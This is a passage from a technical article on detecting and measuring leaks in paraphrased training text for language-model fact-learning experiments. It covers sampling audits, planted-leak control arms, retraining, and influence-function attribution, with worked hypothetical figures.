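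The calculation also gives only an average over the dataset, and leaks are likely to cluster. A source fact that has an obvious implication may leak in most of its paraphrases, while other facts never leak. Suppose a dataset has 100 facts with 30 paraphrases each. A random sample of 100 documents will miss about 36 of the facts entirely. If every paraphrase of one fact leaks, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Reading one paraphrase of each fact takes the same time and is certain to include one.

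If only some of a fact's paraphrases leak, checking one per fact isn't enough. The researchers drew a separate conclusion from Pangolin's German answers, so they needed a separate limit on the share of its paraphrases that could leak. A random sample of 100 chatbot descriptions would include about ten for Pangolin. Even if all ten were clean, about a quarter of Pangolin's 300 paraphrases could still contain German replies. Lowering that limit to about 3% for each of the seven tested chatbots would take nearly 700 descriptions, and at that point it would be easier to read all 2,100.

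Zhang and Stadie also warn against relying on an average leak rate, because a leak matters more on a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly with probability $p_0$ without a leak, and a leak makes it reproduce the answer with probability $w$. Its chance of success is then

$$p_0 + w(1-p_0)$$

The leak therefore adds $w(1-p_0)$. In fact-learning experiments, $p_0$ is often close to zero, so the score rises by almost $w$. At the same leak rate of 1%, 30 leaking paraphrases of one fact can raise accuracy on 100 facts by at most one percentage point, while one leaking paraphrase of each of 30 facts could raise it by as much as 30 points if a single sentence were enough to teach the answer.

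A single sentence often isn't enough to teach a model a fact, as the experiments with invented facts show, but it can have an effect. Zhang and Stadie trained a model on different numbers of documents that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Compared with training on versions of the documents without the outcomes, one document per question reduced the error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. An auditor who finds one leak should therefore check the fact's other paraphrases before deciding how serious the problem is.

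Reading documents one at a time can't reveal everything a model will learn from them. Gisler and colleagues found that even faithful paraphrases can pass on a generator's traits to a model trained on them. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit for private information that trains another model on the generated text, so that faint signals spread over many documents become measurable.

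## Testing whether leaked sentences explain a result

An audit can find leaks in the training text, but the model may have learned little or nothing from them. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied a similar problem in a set of multiple-choice questions. The correct answers came from real documents and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a model trained on them might learn to spot machine-written text. Simple text statistics separated the two slightly better than chance. Xin trained one model on the original questions and another on a version in which every answer had been rewritten in the same way. Restoring one wrong answer's original wording lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so training on the originals had not made the model rely more on signs of machine-written text.

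The result is weak evidence, because each model had a single short training run and scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But experimenters can use the same method to test whether leaked sentences affected a result, by training another model without the suspect text.

### Four versions of the training text

One way to measure the effect of leaks is to train the same model on four versions of the text, called arms. In a hypothetical example, the test asks who created the favourite programming language of each of 1,000 invented people, such as Nadia. Each person has 30 training documents. For 400 of the people, an audit finds that the unrestricted generator named the language's creator in three of those documents.

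| Arm | Training text | Hypothetical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Identical copies of each source fact | 8% |
| Restricted | Paraphrases written under strict limits and checked for leaks | 20% |
| Unrestricted | Paraphrases from a prompt that asks only for variety | 35% |
| Planted | The restricted paraphrases, with three leaks swapped in for each of the same 400 people | 26% |

The 12-point gap between the verbatim and restricted arms estimates how much varied phrasing helps when the text has no known leaks. The 15-point gap between the restricted and unrestricted arms may not come entirely from leaks. A generator that must keep the order of a sentence and add nothing to it also produces less varied text, so the two arms could differ even if the unrestricted paraphrases leaked nothing.

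The planted arm helps separate these effects. It differs from the restricted arm in only 1,200 of 30,000 documents, so the 6-point gap between them is an estimate of what the known leaks contribute. The other 9 points of the unrestricted arm's advantage could come from greater variety, from leaks the audit missed, or from natural leaks that teach the answer better than the planted ones. This calculation assumes that the effects of leaks and variety add up, which may not be true if a leak works better in varied text.

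Another check is to test the models on the source facts. If the unrestricted arm is also better at naming Nadia's favourite language, part of its advantage probably comes from learning the source facts better.

The comparisons work only if the arms are otherwise alike:

- **Documents and tokens.** Xin kept the training sets the same size, and warns that experimenters can otherwise mistake an effect of data quantity for an effect of content. Planted leaks should replace other documents of similar length, not add to them.
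- **Training steps and order.** *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) paired each of five contaminated training runs with a clean run that had the same starting model, number of updates and document order.
- **Lexical diversity.** An experimenter can measure what share of the three-word sequences in a fact's paraphrases occur only once. They can then generate more restricted paraphrases than they need and keep a selection that is about as varied as the unrestricted set. The match will be imperfect, since changes of order are themselves a kind of variety, and the verbatim arm can't be matched at all.

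The number of facts matters too. With 1,000 people and independent answers, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 2 points. With 100 people, the standard error would be about 6 points, so the experiment could easily miss the effect. Asking each question in ten wordings would not fix this, because the answers about one person tend to be right or wrong together.

### Planting leaks at known rates

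The best planted leaks are copies of leaks the audit found. The wording of a leak affects how well a model learns it, so newly invented leaks could give a misleading estimate.

Planting answers in two models can be better than planting them in one. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested models on 2,048 small programming tasks, each of which required a value that the model couldn't work out from the task. One fine-tuned model received the values for half of the tasks, and a second received the rest. Every task therefore had scores from a model that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, so easy tasks couldn't distort the comparison. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from about the 25% expected by chance. These gains came from 64 training examples per task, but Singh weakened the effect of the fine-tuning at test time, so the gains are a poor guide to how much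 a leak would matter in other experiments.

An experimenter should also plant different numbers of leaks for different facts, chosen at random. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale, inserting biographies, book passages and test questions into pretraining data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and training matching models without the insertions. Models memorised a text better when the rest of the training data was smaller, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that inserted benchmark answers had a larger effect when repeated more often, but that the effect faded as training went on. The experimenter therefore needs to spread planted leaks through the training data in the same way as the natural ones, in a dataset of the same size.

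A model may not learn a planted leak, so *CleanScore* (2026) required the leak to raise accuracy on the exact training wording by at least 5 points over a control group. In one study, accuracy was instead 22 points lower than the control group's, so the researchers discarded the study's other result and tried again with a different form of leak. Without this check, they might have concluded that leaks were harmless when the model had not learned them.

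No published study seems to have measured how few reversed or joined sentences can change the result of a fact-learning experiment. Existing experiments compare none with many. For instance, Balesni and colleagues put the two facts about each tested trio either always in the same document or always in separate ones. An experiment could fill this gap by planting 0, 1, 3, 10 or 30 leaking sentences per fact. Until someone runs one, experimenters can't assume that a handful of leaks is harmless.

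### Comparing facts with and without a leak

The test that takes the least compute requires no further training. The experimenter takes the model trained on unrestricted paraphrases and compares its accuracy on facts that leaked with its accuracy on facts that didn't. In the hypothetical experiment, the model answers correctly for 50% of the 400 people whose text contained a leak and 25% of the other 600.

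This 25-point gap probably overstates the effect of the leaks. A generator is more likely to name a language's creator if the creator is famous, and a model is more likely to know a famous creator without any leak. If the restricted arm is available, it can show how large this difference is. Suppose that arm scores 26% on the same 400 people and 16% on the other 600, although it contains no known leaks. The corrected estimate is the difference between the two gaps:

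$$D = (50 - 25) - (26 - 16) = 15 \text{ points}$$

A gain of 15 points on 40% of the people raises overall accuracy by 6 points, the same as the estimate from the planted arm. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* used this kind of calculation, subtracting the gap in a clean model from the gap in a contaminated one. In a real experiment, the two estimates may disagree. $D$ would be too small if some of the facts that passed the audit had also leaked, or if leaks about some people had taught the model something that helped it with others.

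Dropping the leaked facts and reporting the score on the rest can bias the score. Here it would give the unrestricted arm 25%, whereas that arm would have scored about 29% without the effect of the leaks. The 25% is too low because the people who remain are the harder ones. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, showed the problem with simulated test sets in which 30% of the questions had leaked. Dropping those questions recovered the clean score if the leaks were random, but left a test that was too easy if the hard questions had leaked.

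Experimenters also need to group the facts by what the training text contains, not by how the model answered, because choosing questions on which the model has just improved guarantees some apparent improvement. In one test, *CleanScore* looked at 25 leaked questions that the model had begun to answer correctly after training. Accuracy on new versions of these questions had risen by 40 points. The same calculation on 12 newly correct questions that had never leaked gave a rise of 25 points, so much of the 40-point rise may not be due to the leak.

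The same comparison works for facts learned in pretraining. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) removed two-hop questions whose first entity and answer had appeared together in training text. It compared the remaining questions with an unfiltered set that had almost the same mix of relations, and concluded that ignoring these shortcuts can make models look better at combining facts than they are.

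Another easy check is to reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls, but it is poor at detecting leaked paraphrases. The theory is that a model that memorised an answer will struggle with new wording. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applied this check to models with known leaks. When the original test had leaked, accuracy was about 19 points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones, after correcting for the same gap in a clean model. When a paraphrase had leaked, the corrected gap was −9 points, so the check missed the leak. Singh's gains also remained almost as large when the tasks were reworded.

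### Removing the suspect documents and retraining

A stronger test is to replace the suspect documents with clean paraphrases of the same facts and train the model again. If accuracy in the unrestricted arm fell from 35% to 29%, the leaks would account for about 6 points. A second run should replace the same number of harmless documents about the same people, since any change to the training text can move the score a little. All the known leaks about a fact must be removed together, because if three sentences leak the same answer, removing only one may change nothing.

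In their third chatbot experiment, Berglund and colleagues retrained a model without certain documents, though to test the effect of the facts rather than of leaks. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on paraphrased descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, and trained a control model on the same data without the 300 Pangolin descriptions. The two datasets therefore differed by less than 10%.

They then trained both models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded replies more likely. The prompts asked in English how Pangolin would review a film. A reply could earn up to 1 point for positive sentiment and another 10 for being in German, which the prompt never mentioned. The control model never earned the German bonus and ended with an average reward of about 0.95. After 500 steps, the model that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and had an average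 reward of 9.16. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning five times and the reinforcement learning ten times for each, so chance can't explain the difference.

The experiment shows that the Pangolin descriptions, taken together, led the model to the bonus, but it can't show how. If a few of the 300 paraphrases had contained German replies, the control would have lost those examples along with the source fact, and the result would look the same. The evidence against a leak is that Berglund and colleagues had checked the paraphrases by hand for such examples. Training a third model on the Pangolin source fact with only restricted paraphrases would have tested for a leak directly.

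The large difference in reward is also weak evidence of how much the descriptions taught the model before reinforcement learning began. A model that replies in German only occasionally will soon do so often if each German reply receives ten times the reward of an English one, so one or two leaked examples might have been enough to produce those first German replies.

The control had 300 fewer documents, and the researchers don't report replacing them. That probably matters little here, since general practice on 300 more chatbot descriptions is unlikely to make a model speak German. It could matter in an experiment with an expected difference of 6 points.

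### Estimating the influence of each document

Retraining shows the effect of a group of documents, but repeating it for every document is too expensive. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that even approximate versions require hundreds of training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training document $d$ and a test question with its answer $q$, the score is

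$$I(d,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(d)$ describes how the loss on the document changes as each model weight changes, and $\nabla_\theta L(q)$ does the same for the loss on the answer. If the same weight changes would reduce both losses, training on the document makes the answer more likely and the score is high. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how far the weights can move in each direction. Researchers approximate the inverse because computing it exactly is infeasible for a large model.

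Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They noticed that the documents with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently put the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about an invented president and calculated how much each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was".

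Rewordings that kept the name at the end had high influence. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which puts the name first, had much less. Deleting the words about the presidency from that sentence made essentially no difference, so its remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation followed the same pattern. For an English-to-Mandarin prompt, text with English sentences before their Mandarin translations had an influence score of 0.116. The same text with Mandarin first had a score of 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

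These results agree with Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, in which models failed to reverse facts, though they come from a different method. They support using word order to decide which sentences count as leaks in reversal tests. But influence functions estimate only the effect of a small change around the model's final weights. Grosse and colleagues caution that a model could still learn to generalise across word orders through larger changes during training, which the method would miss.

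Paraphrased facts are particularly hard for data attribution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, with 1 to 50 differently worded documents per fact. They measured what share of a fact's $N$ documents were among the $N$ with the highest attribution scores. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 90% to below 10% for a method called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used.

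One cause is the usual loss, whose gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the right token. The key word of a well-learned fact therefore contributes almost nothing to the document's score, while irrelevant words contribute noise. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one that lacks this factor:

$$L' = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

They also averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, the two changes raised the share found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Together, the changes also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes and 30% with neither.

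For invented names, searching for matching words often works as well as influence scores. Word matching performed strongly in Yu and colleagues' tests because each fact had distinctive words. Jiao and colleagues made it less useful by changing names in the training documents, and most gradient methods then did better than word matching. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best gradient method found 63% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, compared with 31% for word matching. Influence scores are therefore most likely to help with leaks that use a nickname or a description instead of the name.

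A high score doesn't prove a leak, because the sentences that link Nadia to Scala should also have high scores if the model really works out who created her favourite language. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter can use Grosse and colleagues' method of editing sentences. The experimenter scores "Her favourite language is Martin Odersky's Scala", deletes "Martin Odersky's" and scores it again. If the score barely changes, the added name probably had little effect. If it drops sharply, the experimenter should remove that sentence and others like it first when retraining the model.
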